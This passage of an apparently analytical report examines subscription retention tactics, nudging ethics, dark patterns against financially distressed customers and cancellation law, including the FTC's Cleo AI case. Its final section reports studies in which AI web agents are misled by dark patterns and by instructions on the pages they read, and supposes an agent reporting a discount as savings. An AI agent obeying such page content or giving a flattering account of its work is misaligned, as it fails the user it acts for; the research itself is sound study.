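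The company therefore can't defend the screen by showing that distressed customers fall for it no more often than others. This also exposes a gap in the wording of the proposed Article 5(3), which covers people whose troubles impair their judgement but not people who think clearly and have no money to spare. The FCA's resilience driver covers both groups.

### The detection dilemma

To give distressed customers extra help, a company has to know who they are. It can infer this from failed payments, shrinking balances or frequent borrowing. But it can use the same inference to identify who will find a discount hardest to refuse.

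Suppose the company behind the app builds a model that correctly flags 700 of its 1,000 distressed customers and wrongly flags 900 of the other 9,000. It could offer all 1,600 a few months without fees. It could also send them the retention message from the earlier example, which earned £2.38 for each distressed customer and lost 26p on each of the others. If the flagged customers responded like the rest of their groups, the company would make about £1,430 from the message. It would use the same list either way, and a more accurate model would improve both the help and the targeting.

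Companies can also identify vulnerable customers and then do little for them. *FCA urges firms to be clearer about support for vulnerable customers* (Tuahene, 2026) reports on a review in which the FCA asked firms how they adapted their products for these customers. Many described how they identified such people, and the FCA told firms to consider how to meet the needs they found. *New Zealand law lags where dark patterns target the vulnerable* (University of Auckland, 2026) describes research on companies that use such knowledge against vulnerable people. Its examples include egg-freezing companies that target women anxious about their fertility, and the promotion of digital assets to people who are poor or know little about finance.

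If a company tries to avoid the problem by refusing to infer distress, it can't offer distressed customers targeted help. It might still exploit them, because an uplift model can single them out without labelling them as distressed.

The proposed Digital Fairness Act could discourage companies from finding out whether their customers are vulnerable. It would ban personalised prices that are likely to harm vulnerable consumers, but only if the company knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is vulnerable. Companies would not have to process extra personal data to find out. This protects customers' privacy, but it also means that a company that never checks is less likely to break the rule than one that does.

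When the Commission consulted on the law in 2025, its concerns included advertising that exploits "financial challenges", according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission consults on Digital Fairness Act* (2025). The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities in general. This broader ban would have depended less on what the company knew about each person. The proposal's article on personalised advertising omits it, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out.

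The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2026), a data policy think tank, objects that protecting people by category of vulnerability, such as age or health, could conflict with existing data protection rules. The objection is stronger for health than for arrears, because EU law gives special protection to health data but not to ordinary financial data. The lack of special protection also makes it easier for a company to use signs of financial distress for its own ends.

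Some protections avoid the dilemma because they apply to everyone. A company can remove a misleading button or make cancellation easy without knowing anyone's bank balance. But to waive fees for people who can't pay, it has to find them or wait for them to ask. It could put an "I'm having trouble paying" option on the cancellation screen, but some customers will not want to admit this to a company that is trying to keep them.

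## Nudges and the conditions that make them acceptable

*Nudge*, the 2008 book by Thaler and Sunstein that made the idea famous, defines a nudge as a feature of choice architecture (the way options are presented) that predictably alters behaviour "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives". A cafeteria that puts the fruit in front of the chocolate cake is nudging its customers, but banning the cake or doubling its price would not count as a nudge.

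Much of the debate about nudging concerns governments and employers, which at least claim to want what is good for the people they steer. A retention team can use the same techniques, and it has a motive to call its prompts nudges because the word sounds harmless. Whether a prompt is acceptable depends on whether it meets the conditions that defenders of nudging set.

### What defenders require

A nudge should be easy to avoid. When a cafeteria puts fruit in front of the cake, someone who wants cake can still reach it easily. On a cancellation screen, turning an offer down should take no more effort than accepting it.

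The designer should also be willing to defend the nudge in public. Thaler and Sunstein take this condition from the philosopher John Rawls, whose publicity principle bars a government from adopting a policy that it could not or would not defend openly to its citizens. A company could apply the principle by writing down what its system does and imagining that description on the customer's screen. For the invented cash-advance app, an honest description might be "We show this offer to people whose last payment failed, because they are more likely to accept it." A marketing department would probably not approve that sentence, which suggests that the offer fails the condition.

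Finally, the nudge should make customers better off "as judged by themselves", not by the designer. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, describes people's own judgements as a good but imperfect test of their welfare. This condition is demanding for a company that profits when customers stay, because its revenue is the same whether or not they are glad they did.

### The company's argument

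A company could defend its retention prompts like this:

1. Every cancellation screen influences customers, because it has to present the options somehow.
2. Our screen leaves every option open, including cancelling.
3. Customers who stay often say later that they are glad they did.
4. So our retention prompts are legitimate nudges.

The first premise is true, as the cafeteria example showed, but it does not justify any particular screen. In *The Ethics of Nudging* (2015), Sunstein likewise argues that it is pointless to object to nudging in general but reasonable to object to particular nudges.

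Some critics reply that influencing choices is unavoidable but shaping them on purpose is not. Pedersen (2022) defends the practice in *In Defense of Intentionally Shaping People's Choices*, but reports the critics' complaint that the designer imposes his own will on other people. *Nudge and the manipulation of choice* argues that policymakers take on responsibility when they intervene intentionally. Even a cancellation screen sketched in an afternoon influences customers, but a company that tests 40 versions and keeps whichever produces the fewest cancellations has also chosen the direction of that influence, and can't excuse it by saying that every screen needs some layout.

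The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Bryan Welch develop this criticism in *To Nudge or Not to Nudge*. Collins (2018) quotes the paper at length in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* Hausman and Welch accept that nudges barely affect freedom, meaning the range of options a person can choose. But they argue that nudges can reduce people's autonomy, "the extent to which they have control over their own evaluations and deliberation". An employer that sets up a voluntary pension scheme gives its staff a new option, which accounts for most of the effect on their savings. But if the employer designs the scheme around known weaknesses in how its staff make decisions, it is pushing them toward a particular choice.

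Hausman and Welch think hidden influence on people's choices can be more troubling than open coercion. A driver who wears a seat belt because the law requires it still decides to obey. If subliminal messages worked, a viewer who brushed his teeth because of one would not have made any such decision.

They accept some nudges, including unavoidable influences on choice. They also see little threat in measures that counteract poor decisions without favouring an option, such as a cooling-off period or a requirement to choose. Another test is whether the design distorts people's thinking more than it would otherwise be distorted. A chatbot that asks "Cancel now or keep your plan?" above two equal buttons does well on these tests, but it does badly if it tells a worried customer that she is giving up on her goals, because this adds guilt to a decision about £8.

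Sunstein (2016), in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, replies that people keep their agency as long as they remain free to choose. His favourite example is a satnav, which suggests a route that drivers can ignore without penalty. Nudges like this improve what he calls navigability by helping people reach their own goals, and he thinks most ethical objections to them are weak.

This is a good defence of a reminder that a payment is due tomorrow. It is a weaker defence of a save offer, because a customer who types "cancel" has already said what she wants. The company could answer that her real aim is to get through the month without overdraft charges, and that cancelling makes this harder. Sometimes that will be true, but the company would need evidence about her finances to know.

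### Open options and easy ones

The second premise, that every option remains open, is weaker than the condition that a nudge be easy to avoid. How easy it is to refuse depends on the customer's circumstances. A customer with a free evening can compare a pause, a discount and a cancel button. Someone reading the same screen on a work break, with the fee due at midnight, may press whichever button seems to stop the payment soonest. The evidence on scarcity does not show that she will choose badly, but the company can't assume that a screen its own staff find easy is easy for her. If the company adds steps that make leaving harder, it is using sludge rather than a nudge.

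People also seem to dislike designs that rely on their doing nothing. Sunstein discusses a survey of 952 Swedes and Americans about eight nudges, most of which had majority support in both countries. But fewer than half of the Americans accepted a carbon fee that airlines would add to fares unless the passenger opted out, even though opting out would have been free. Sunstein suggests this is probably because people think designers should not use inertia or inattention against them, at least when the result is expensive or morally troubling to them. A subscription fee that restarts automatically after a pause also relies on inertia.

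The definition of a nudge also rules out significant changes to economic incentives, and Sunstein says that a subsidy is not a nudge. A £4 discount that halves the app's monthly fee could still pass as a nudge for a customer with savings, because £4 may be too little to matter to them, but it is a significant financial incentive for someone with £3 in the bank. That doesn't make the discount wrong, since shops cut prices every day, but the company has to defend it on other grounds.

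### When the nudge produces the approval

The third premise relies on what customers say afterwards. One problem is that most customers who stay were going to stay anyway. In the earlier example, a message raised the number of distressed customers who stayed from 600 to 720 out of 1,000. Suppose that 480 of the original 600 are glad they stayed, but only 30 of the extra 120 are. In a survey of everyone who stayed, 510 of the 720, or 71%, would say they were glad, even though three-quarters of the customers whose decision the message changed were not.

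Even if the company could identify those 120 and ask only them, their approval would not settle the matter, because the nudge may have produced it. Sunstein separates three kinds of cases. In the simplest, people know what they want. Luke, who has heart disease, wants to take his medication but forgets, so his doctor texts him reminders. In the second, people struggle with self-control. Joan, a student, wants to drink less and does after learning how little most students drink. In both cases the nudge helps someone do what they already wanted to do.

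The third kind is harder. Mary's health insurer enrols her in its cheap Bronze plan, and she is content with it. She would have been just as content if it had enrolled her in the more expensive Gold plan. Sunstein concedes that the insurer cannot use her approval to decide which plan to choose. He suggests investigating people's welfare directly, or finding out what informed people select when they have to make an active choice. He still thinks the standard is useful because it rules out any result that people dislike.

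In *Better off, as judged by themselves*, a reply to Sunstein, Sugden (2017) doubts that approval is stable enough even for that. Sunstein imagined Thomas, a patient who agrees to an operation after his doctor emphasises what he could lose without it. Sugden adds that, just before the operation, Thomas might read a website emphasising its risks and wish he had refused. Thomas's view of what is best for him depends on how someone has described the choice, so the doctor can't use that view to decide how to describe it.

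One possible solution is to ask what Thomas would prefer if he were fully informed and made no errors of reasoning. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, objects that this is hard to reconcile with behavioural economists' finding that people do not have a stable ranking of the alternatives. Sugden likewise sees no psychological basis for assuming that people have such preferences underlying their mistakes.

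Unlike Mary, a customer who asks to cancel has already stated a preference. If she then accepts an offer and says a month later that she is glad, her two judgements conflict. Sunstein leaves open whether the earlier or the later one should count. The company assumes that it should be the later one, which the company helped to produce.

### What a watchful customer could notice

The argument also has no premise about publicity, perhaps because many nudges work less well when people know about them. Bovens (2008) writes in *The Ethics of Nudge* that these techniques "work best in the dark". His example is people who add an expensive radio when buying a new car but would never pay the same price for it the next day. When someone points this out, they usually try to be more consistent.

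Bovens distinguishes between announcing a type of influence and making each use of it visible. A government could announce that it was putting subliminal images into television programmes, and viewers still could not spot a particular image. He asks only that a watchful person could recognise each nudge and work out its purpose, which is possible with a cafeteria display but not with a subliminal image. He does not insist on a sign beside every nudge, since a sign might stop the nudge from working.

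Personalisation makes the test harder to pass. *Hypernudge* (Yeung, 2016) gives that name to nudges that an algorithm tailors to each person and keeps updating. A speed hump is a fixed nudge, the same for an ambulance as for a speeding car, whereas Google Maps calculates a new route if a driver misses a turn. Yeung describes three uses of the data: to adjust the choices each person sees on screen, to supply the company with information for other purposes, and to refine the system using trends across the population.

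A watchful customer of the cash-advance app can see that her "keep my plan" button is large, but not that other customers get two equal buttons or that a failed payment triggered the difference. Her screen might therefore fail Bovens's test even though nothing on it is hidden. A short explanation of why she is seeing the offer would help if it gave the real reason.

Sunstein and Yeung both use satnav as an example. Sunstein finds it reassuring because the driver picks the destination, while Yeung worries about systems that pursue a company's aims. If a customer refuses a discount, a retention system can recalculate, as a satnav does, and offer her a pause, but it still pursues the goal the company chose.

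A company might respond that its customers agreed to personalisation in the terms of service. Yeung cites an estimate that reading every privacy policy a person encounters online would take 244 hours a year. She also argues that deception would need specific consent, beyond agreement to data processing. She admits that liberal theories based on individual choice offer few objections to commercial techniques that are not obviously deceptive, such as designs that keep people logged in, once users have been told about them and have agreed. She regards this as a weakness of those theories.

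With newer systems, the company itself may not know why a nudge works. In an A/B test, a company shows different versions of a design to different users. Dickinson (2026), in *Dark Patterns and Consumer Protection Law for App Makers*, points out that a version can win because it confuses people. Swapping the "yes" and "no" buttons, for instance, might increase sign-ups to a mailing list. In the delivery-app campaign described earlier, the AI system ran for seven months without marketers refining its messages. Nobody can honestly defend a winning message in public without knowing whether it informed people or confused them.

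Openness does not always make a nudge acceptable. *Nudge and the manipulation of choice* argues that a nudge can satisfy the publicity principle and still be unacceptable. Parmer (2023) argues in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* that people can reason well under a nudge while the designer relies on their reasoning to lead them to the designer's own goal. Sunstein thinks a convincing objection to a nudge is very unlikely if its ends are legitimate and it is fully transparent and subject to public scrutiny, but he makes an exception for manipulation, especially when people have not consented to it.

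### A nudge that changed the choice but not the debt

A well-intentioned nudge may change what people choose without improving their finances. The clearest evidence comes from British credit cards, where cardholders can set up an automatic payment of the minimum due, a fixed amount or the full balance. Because the minimum shrinks as the debt does, someone who owes £1,000 at 18.9% interest, spends nothing more and pays only the minimum will take 18 years and 6 months to clear the debt. Paying a fixed £25 a month would clear it in 5 years and 1 month and save over £750 in interest.

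The FCA considered requiring lenders to hide the option to pay only the minimum automatically. Guttman-Kenney, Adams and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on 40,708 new cards from a large lender and published the results as *The Semblance of Success in Nudging Consumers to Pay Down Credit Card Debt*. About half of the cardholders who went to set up an automatic payment saw all three options: minimum, fixed and full. The rest saw only fixed and full, but could still phone to ask for the minimum.

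| Outcome | Minimum shown | Minimum hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set up automatic minimum payments | 36.9% | 9.6% |
| Paid exactly the minimum | 30.1% | 23.1% |
| Missed a payment | 3.7% | 4.1% |
| Average debt after payment | £1,963 | £1,967 |

The first row shows sign-ups by the second statement. The other rows show figures at the seventh statement, about six months after the card opened. In those rows, the figures for the nudged group are the figures for people who saw every option plus the estimated effect of the nudge. The £4 difference in debt is statistically indistinguishable from zero, with a range from a £30 fall to a £38 rise. Guttman-Kenney and colleagues calculate that debt would have fallen by about 4.5% if the nudge had changed only the type of automatic payment.

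Cardholders offset the nudge in several ways. Many chose a fixed payment barely above the minimum, and the minimum rose to the same amount as their balances grew. Those with higher automatic payments paid less manually. Some set up no automatic payment, which explains the small rise in missed payments, though serious arrears did not increase.

The main reason seems to be that people did not have the money. Of the 3,753 cardholders whose bank records the researchers could see, half had balances that fell to roughly zero at some point in the 90 days before opening the card.

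The people who gave up on automatic payments because of the nudge tended to have lower incomes and credit scores. Anyone could still get the missing option by phone, but hiding it left some poorer customers without protection against forgetting a bill. "Every option remains open" may therefore not mean the same thing for everyone.

A second lender pulled out after a week because it was worried by how many customers were choosing differently. It could not have known that their debts would probably not change. Guttman-Kenney and colleagues note that lenders have no incentive to test or publicise ways to reduce debt, because they earn interest on it.

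Other attempts have also failed. *Do nudges reduce borrowing and consumer confusion in the credit card market?* (Adams, Guttman-Kenney and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments with 183,441 British cardholders. One added nudges to monthly statements, and the other sent letters and emails to people who were automatically paying the minimum. Neither reduced long-run debt. In a follow-up survey, 96% of respondents underestimated how long it would take to clear a debt by paying only the minimum, but correcting them did not give them more money for repayments.

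*Targeting Higher Credit Card Payments* (Guttman-Kenney, 2025) reports an experiment that hid the minimum payment from some of the 6,714 users of an American lender's payment app. After six statements, they were paying no more than the other users. In an earlier online experiment with imaginary bills, hiding the minimum had raised payments by 12.4% of the balance. In the app, people often first entered less than the minimum, saw a warning and raised the payment to the minimum or just above it, so the minimum was probably pushing their payments up.

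A retention team that reports how many customers accepted its offer has evidence similar to the first row of the table, but it needs evidence similar to the last row to claim that the offer helped them.

### The free pause and the discount

The free pause does fairly well on Hausman and Welch's distinction because it gives the overdrawn customer a new option. She may want a month without the fee and access to advances afterwards. The end of the pause is harder to defend. If the fee restarts automatically and she is as inattentive as the average subscriber in the payment-card study, who made an active choice in 18% of months, she would pay for between five and six months on average, or about £44, before thinking about it. She may well remember sooner, since she has just tried to cancel.

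The company could instead close the account at the end of the pause unless she restarts it. She would have the same options, but if she forgot, the account would close, as she originally asked. This version is also easy to defend in public, since the company can print "We'll close your account on 1 March unless you restart it" on the button. However, a customer who was counting on an advance in March could find the account closed. A reminder a week beforehand would reduce that risk, and a company confident that its customers want to come back should have little objection to sending one.

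The discount is a price cut, so only its presentation can be a nudge. A screen that displays "50% off" in large type and omits the £84 the customer will pay over the year if she does nothing encourages her to judge the deal when it looks most attractive. She may judge it differently in the fourth month, when she is charged £8. Sugden's objection applies here because the company can get either judgment by choosing when to ask her.

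Sunstein suggests looking at informed, active choices. The company could do this by showing the £84 beside the offer to a random group of customers, then asking them in the fourth month whether they want to continue at full price. If nearly as many accept and continue, that is some evidence that they want the deal. If far fewer do, the original offer depended on customers not seeing the total, or worked "in the dark", as Bovens would put it. Even customers who saw the total and agreed to it could end the year with more overdraft charges than if they had left.

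## Obstacles to cancelling

A company can keep customers without persuading them to stay if it makes cancelling tedious enough. For a customer who is short of money, each month of delay means another fee she may not be able to afford. But a step that slows people down can also protect them, as when a bank asks someone to confirm a large payment to a stranger, so banning every delay would be a mistake.

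### Friction, sludge and obstruction

Friction is the time, effort or steps required to do something, whether they protect or harm the person doing it. Sludge is friction that makes it harder for people to act in their own interests. The same step can therefore be sludge for some customers and useful to others, such as a confirmation screen that hinders people who have decided to cancel but helps anyone who pressed the wrong button.

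Obstruction is a dark pattern in which a company deliberately makes it hard for people to do something it does not want them to do. It might accept cancellations only by phone, or have a chatbot answer each request to cancel with another offer. The presentation *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Strahilevitz, 2022) lists obstruction and nagging as techniques that rarely or never involve fraud. Every word on a six-screen cancellation path can be true, so a law that banned only deception would not cover it.

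A company can make a customer one honest offer to stay without obstructing her cancellation. When she asks to cancel, she sees an accurate description of the offer beside a working cancel button. This takes her a few seconds, and she may want the offer.

Cancellation steps become a problem as companies add more of them, because each one stops some of the people who got past the last. Suppose 200 customers of the invented cash-advance app try to cancel in a month, and each extra screen makes 10% of those who reach it give up. One screen stops 20 people. Five stop about 82, who together pay £656 for the following month, but a manager reviewing any one of the five would see only 10% of customers giving up there.

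### Experiments with obstacles

In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) measured how people respond when saying no takes more work. They surveyed a large sample of American adults, weighted to resemble the country's online population, about their attitudes to privacy. They then falsely told participants that they had been signed up for a data protection plan, with a free trial followed by a monthly fee. The researchers disclosed the deception afterwards.

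One group could simply accept or decline a data protection plan. A second group, shown mild dark patterns, saw a recommended "accept" button and a vaguer one marked "Other options". Anyone who chose the vaguer button had to select a sentence saying that they did not wish to protect their data or credit history. In the aggressive version, people who still declined had to go through three screens of information with ten-second countdowns. They then faced a confusing question in which answering "No, cancel" meant accepting the plan.

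| Result | Plain choice | Mild dark patterns | Aggressive dark patterns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted the plan | 11% | 26% | 42% |
| Accepted, if people who quit count as refusing | 11% | 25% | 37% |
| Expressed anger | 5.7% | 6.1% | 12.8% |
| Felt free to refuse (7 = perfectly free) | 6.2 | 5.8 | 4.7 |

Declining was a little like cancelling because the participants believed they were already enrolled, but none of them had used the service. The aggressive version mixed delays with trick wording, so nobody can tell how much of the rise to 42% came from the delays alone.

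The dark patterns worsened the mood of people who declined the plan, but not of those who accepted it. A company that surveyed only the customers it had kept would therefore find little sign of a problem, and one that used the milder dark patterns would get few complaints from anyone.

A second experiment, with 3,777 people, tested other designs and varied the monthly price of a fictitious plan after its free month. At $8.99 a month 19.8% accepted, and at $38.99 17.3% did, a difference that was not statistically significant. Half of the participants also had to answer whether they would "prefer not to decline" the plan. A third of them said yes, which signed them up, but only half of those people realised that they had accepted.

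Nearly three-quarters of the participants in the second experiment said they were at least somewhat likely to cancel after the free month. Strahilevitz thinks this greatly overstates how many would have cancelled, which fits the payment-card evidence on people who forget or delay.

Outside the laboratory, even one extra click can affect what people choose. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) had people install a browser extension that randomly changed the cookie consent banners they saw while browsing. Hiding some options behind an extra click was the most effective dark pattern, and purely visual changes had smaller effects. People probably care more about an £8 fee than about cookies, so they may click further to avoid it.

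### Cleo AI

The US case closest to the invented app concerns Cleo AI, a cash-advance company. In its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025), the FTC alleged that Cleo misled people about what they would get and then made it hard for some of them to cancel.

Cleo sold two subscriptions, Plus at $5.99 a month and Builder at $14.99. From about March 2023 it advertised advances of up to $250 to Plus customers. A new customer connected a bank account and chose a plan, with Plus already selected. Cleo then used an AI risk classifier, which scored applicants on their bank data and other details, to determine whether to offer an advance and how much to offer. Cleo told the customer only that she was "eligible for an advance". She learned the amount after she had subscribed, entered her payment details and had a payment date.

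Of the Plus customers who received an advance between the start of Cleo's $250 advertising and the day the company learned of the FTC's investigation, 0.3% got $250 and most got less than $45. Cleo also limited first-time customers to $100, regardless of the advertised amount. One employee asked whether the company could disclose the amounts "before taking money from people", and joked about hiding in a bunker for having asked. Customers who wanted the money "today" had to pay a further $3.99 to $9.99, and even then it could arrive the next day.

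Until at least late 2023, customers could not cancel in the app while they had an advance outstanding. If they contacted customer service, staff told them that they had to repay in full first, and often that the "system" would not allow a cancellation. Meanwhile the monthly fee continued, so the customers who had the most difficulty repaying had to keep paying it the longest. Someone who borrowed $45 on the Plus plan and needed three months to repay it would have paid $17.97 in subscription fees, or 40% of the advance.

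A lender has good reason to want its money back, but Cleo could have ended the subscription and still collected the advance.

Cleo's AI classifier set the size of advances, but a blunt rule about outstanding balances, which needed no AI, kept people subscribed. The FTC did not allege that Cleo used a model to predict who would leave or to choose whom to obstruct. The classifier matters to the case because it gave Cleo the figure customers most needed before subscribing, the size of their advance, and Cleo withheld it until they had paid.

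Cleo denied the allegations but agreed to pay $17 million to settle them, so no court decided whether they were true. The FTC's settlement order requires Cleo to disclose subscription terms clearly, get customers' express informed consent before charging them, and provide a simple way to cancel. The FTC sent customers refunds in October 2026.

Brigit, another American cash-advance app, had agreed in 2023 to pay $18 million over similar FTC allegations, including that it blocked customers from cancelling a $9.99 monthly membership. According to the FTC, Amazon instead made customers go through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options to cancel Prime, a process its employees called "Iliad", after Homer's long epic. Amazon simplified the process in 2023, shortly before the FTC sued, and settled in 2025 for $2.5 billion without admitting wrongdoing.

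Amazon customers could cancel if they were patient enough to finish the process, whatever their bank balance, whereas Cleo customers who couldn't repay what they owed couldn't cancel at all. Amazon's design probably trapped far more people, but Cleo's was worse for someone in financial distress.

### Cancellation law in the United States

The FTC based its cancellation claim against Cleo on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA). The law covers online "negative option" sales, in which a company treats a customer's silence as consent to a charge. The law requires companies to disclose all the important terms before taking billing details, get express informed consent before charging, and provide a simple mechanism to stop recurring charges.

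*Explaining negative option billing* (Rijo, 2026) traces the law to a Senate investigation of membership clubs. Online shops had passed their customers' card numbers to the clubs, which then charged people who had never given the clubs those numbers. A 1973 FTC rule was little help because it covered only plans, such as book clubs, in which the seller announces each shipment of goods and sends it unless the customer declines.

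ROSCA does not define "simple". The FTC tried to clarify the standard in October 2024 with its "click-to-cancel" rule, which would have required cancelling to be at least as easy as signing up. By then the agency was receiving nearly 70 complaints a day about recurring charges, up from 42 in 2021. An earlier draft would also have made companies ask customers whether they wanted to hear a save offer before presenting one, but the FTC dropped that requirement.

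A federal appeals court struck down the FTC's click-to-cancel rule on 8 July 2025, six days before companies had to comply, because the FTC had skipped a preliminary analysis that the law requires when a rule will affect the economy by more than $100 million. The court did not decide whether companies should have to make cancelling easy.

In March 2026 the FTC restarted its negative option rulemaking with a notice that contains questions but no draft rule. One of the questions is whether the country needs a new rule at all (Regulatory Oversight, *FTC Revives Negative Option Rulemaking*, 2026). Comments closed on 13 April, after which the agency could propose a rule or take no further action (Covington, *FTC Launches New Rulemaking on the Negative Option Rule*, 2026).

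Companies can renew subscriptions automatically and still give customers an easy way to cancel, so the advantages of automatic renewal don't justify making cancellation difficult. Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Seeks Comment on Potential Updates to Negative Option Rule* reports that Christopher Mufarrige, who directs the FTC's consumer protection bureau, credits automatic renewal with "lowering transaction costs" and preventing interruptions to a service. For example, a household that forgets to renew its insurance stays covered.

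In the absence of a federal rule, New York City and Visa have set their own. Under the city's rule, in force from October 2026, subscriptions must be as easy to cancel as to start (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026, *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*). Visa requires companies that offer free trials to send customers a cancellation link at least seven days before the first charge.

A standard that compares cancelling with signing up is weak when signing up takes many steps. Signing up for Cleo's app meant sharing personal information, linking a bank account, choosing a plan, selecting an income account and entering payment details. A cancellation path with as many screens could pass as equally easy, even though the company needs almost none of that information to end a subscription.

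### Cancellation law in the UK and the EU

The UK's approach avoids this weakness because it regulates the cancellation process itself. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, customers must be able to end a subscription in a straightforward way, without steps that are "not reasonably necessary". According to Mondaq's *Time to start preparing for the new UK subscription contracts regime*, the other main duties are to send reminders before a free trial ends or a contract renews, and to allow customers 14 days to cancel, both at the start and after a renewal payment falls due. For the inattentive subscribers in the payment-card study, the reminders and the second cancellation period could matter more than easy cancellation, which helps only people who remember to cancel.

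The wording is ambiguous about save offers. A strict reading could rule out even one offer screen, because a company doesn't need to make an offer to end a contract, while a looser reading would allow a screen that the customer can dismiss with a click.

After two delays, the government planned to bring these rules into force in spring 2027, then moved the date forward to January 2027 as part of a cost-of-living package. According to TLT's *DMCC Act subscription contracts regime brought forward by the PM*, only the timing changed. The draft guidance gives 1 January as the start date, but Parliament still has to approve the regulations.

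The UK's new subscription rules will not help many financially distressed customers. According to Subscription Compass' *UK subscription rules January 2027*, which follows the official drafts, the rules do not cover contracts signed before they take effect, and they exclude financial services, telecoms and utilities. Those industries have their own regulators. In finance, the FCA's Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and restricts unreasonable barriers. Still, a British gym will have to follow the new exit rules, while a cash-advance app probably won't.

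Since 19 June 2026, companies selling online to consumers in the EU have had to provide a prominent withdrawal button. Mondaq's *UK subscriptions rules set to be delayed to autumn 2026* explains that the button must be available throughout the customer's legal withdrawal period. For most online contracts that is 14 days, so the button doesn't help a customer who loses her job in the sixth month of a subscription. If the proposed Digital Fairness Act becomes law, its articles on subscriptions could extend protection beyond the withdrawal period.

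### Telling protective friction from sludge

A company can defend almost any obstacle to cancelling as being for the customer's own good. That defence is easier to check if we ask whom the step serves, whether customers face the same step when signing up, and whether they can end it by refusing once.

One way to judge whom a step serves is to ask whether the company would keep it at a loss. A bank that delays a suspicious transfer annoys some customers and earns nothing from the delay, whereas a subscription company that makes customers wait three days to cancel may collect another fee. A company that earns money from a step should have evidence that customers benefit too, although the earnings alone do not prove that the step is harmful.

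The second test draws on Strahilevitz's proposal that companies treat opposite choices symmetrically. If a customer who declines a service has to answer "Are you sure?", so should a customer who accepts it. If an app keeps asking people to turn location tracking on, it should ask those who have it on whether they want to turn it off, and just as often. A company that believes people make hasty decisions about subscriptions should slow down sign-ups as well as cancellations.

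Strahilevitz allows exceptions, including for obstacles to options that few consumers would prefer. A retention team could abuse this exception by pointing out that only 2% of customers cancel in a given month. The relevant group is customers who have pressed "cancel", most of whom presumably want to cancel.

A protective step should end when the customer says no. A warning informs her the first time she reads it, but by the third time it mostly adds clicks that may make her give up on cancelling.

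When a driver cancels her car insurance because she can't afford the premium, the insurer can justifiably show a screen warning her that her cover will end at midnight and that driving without insurance is illegal. The warning keeps some customers paying, but it also protects her from a fine and protects anyone she might hit. Requiring proof of a new policy before letting her cancel would be obstruction, since she may have sold the car. An insurer that knows a customer is paying for duplicate cover should also tell her before she renews. If it warns people only when they are leaving, it seems to care more about its premiums than their safety.

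A delay before borrowing is harder to judge. Suppose the cash-advance app makes customers wait 24 hours for a third advance in the same month. The company loses some business, and customers get time to consider whether another advance will leave them short next payday. But waiting can also hurt them. One Cleo customer needed $35 for petrol and food for their son, and wrote that they could not wait 24 hours. Letting customers return the money without charge during the following day would give them time to reconsider without delaying urgent purchases. If the app uses a delay anyway, it should not charge customers to skip it, because the fee would give the company a reason to make the wait longer.

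Whether a save offer to a customer in arrears is legitimate depends on its terms. Suppose a customer owes an app £16 for two missed months and asks to cancel, and the app offers to write off the debt if she stays for six more months at £8 a month. She would pay £48 to escape a £16 debt, and might accept because she can't pay £16 today. The offer doesn't serve her unless she has a use for six more months of the app. It would be better to cancel the subscription at once and offer the same repayment plan or write-off whether she stays or leaves. The app could then make one offer to stay, which she could judge on its merits because her debt relief wouldn't depend on it.

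None of the tests settles every case. An honest insurer, for example, may not know whether its warning saves more people from accidents than it keeps in policies they can't afford. But Cleo's bar on cancelling fails all three tests. It brought in fees from people who wanted to leave, customers faced no similar obstacle when they joined, and repeatedly refusing to stay had no effect.

### Sending an AI agent to cancel

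A customer could have her own AI agent cancel for her. Web agents are AI systems that use websites on a person's behalf by reading pages, clicking buttons and filling in forms. They don't feel guilty about cancelling, and they can wait in a queue for 20 minutes without taking up much of the user's time. If agents cancelled reliably, obstruction would no longer be profitable.

Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *DECEPTICON*, found that AI agents were worse than people at getting past obstacles. They built 600 tasks on artificial websites and added 100 from saved copies of real ones. Each task contained a dark pattern that the agent could avoid. On the artificial sites, obstruction led to the outcome the designer wanted in 97% of attempts by four models with a simple browsing set-up and 89% of attempts by two more elaborate agents, compared with 44% for people.

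When the researchers removed the dark patterns, the agents completed at least 98.7% of the same tasks, which suggests that the dark patterns had caused the failures. Cuvin and colleagues suspect that agents follow instructions too readily, including those on the page. One agent correctly identified a double negative about sharing personal data as deceptive and worked out what it meant, but still chose the wrong answer, much like the people who agreed that they would "prefer not to decline".

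Warning the AI agents about dark patterns made the patterns 12% less effective on average. Adding a second model to point out the patterns made them 28.6% less effective, but it helped less with obstacles that took several steps to get around. A long cancellation path is that kind of obstacle.

Cuvin and colleagues also report that larger models were more susceptible to dark patterns. In one model family, the patterns' success rate rose from 38.5% for the smallest model to 73.7% for the largest. The smallest model completed only 11.7% of the tasks, so part of the difference may be because it was too weak to get far. GPT-5 did somewhat better than the older GPT-4o, so newer models do not always do worse.

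All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released far more capable ones. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results. It inserted dark patterns into 55 live consumer websites and compared five agents with 29 people. Agents and people had similar weaknesses. Both avoided hidden information, trick wording and preselected options less than half the time, but they avoided guilt-inducing wording and fake signs of popularity more than 85% of the time. Signs of popularity had fooled most of the agents in *DECEPTICON*, a difference that may be due to how the two studies built their tasks. *SusBench* did not test obstruction, so it can't show whether agents have become better at cancelling.

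The customer's instructions to the agent will also matter. An agent told to "cancel this and refuse any offer" leaves the company little room to change the outcome, but one told to "help me spend less" could accept half price for three months and report that it had saved the customer £12. A company can also demand a phone call or an identity check that only the customer can complete, and present this as security.

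Agents may also shift the burden of cancelling onto fewer customers. Those who can afford a good agent, and trust it with their bank login, would cancel quickly. The company would then collect its extra fees from those who still clicked through the five screens themselves, and people in financial distress could easily make up a larger share of that group than they do today.

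## Manipulation in conversation and in mental-health services

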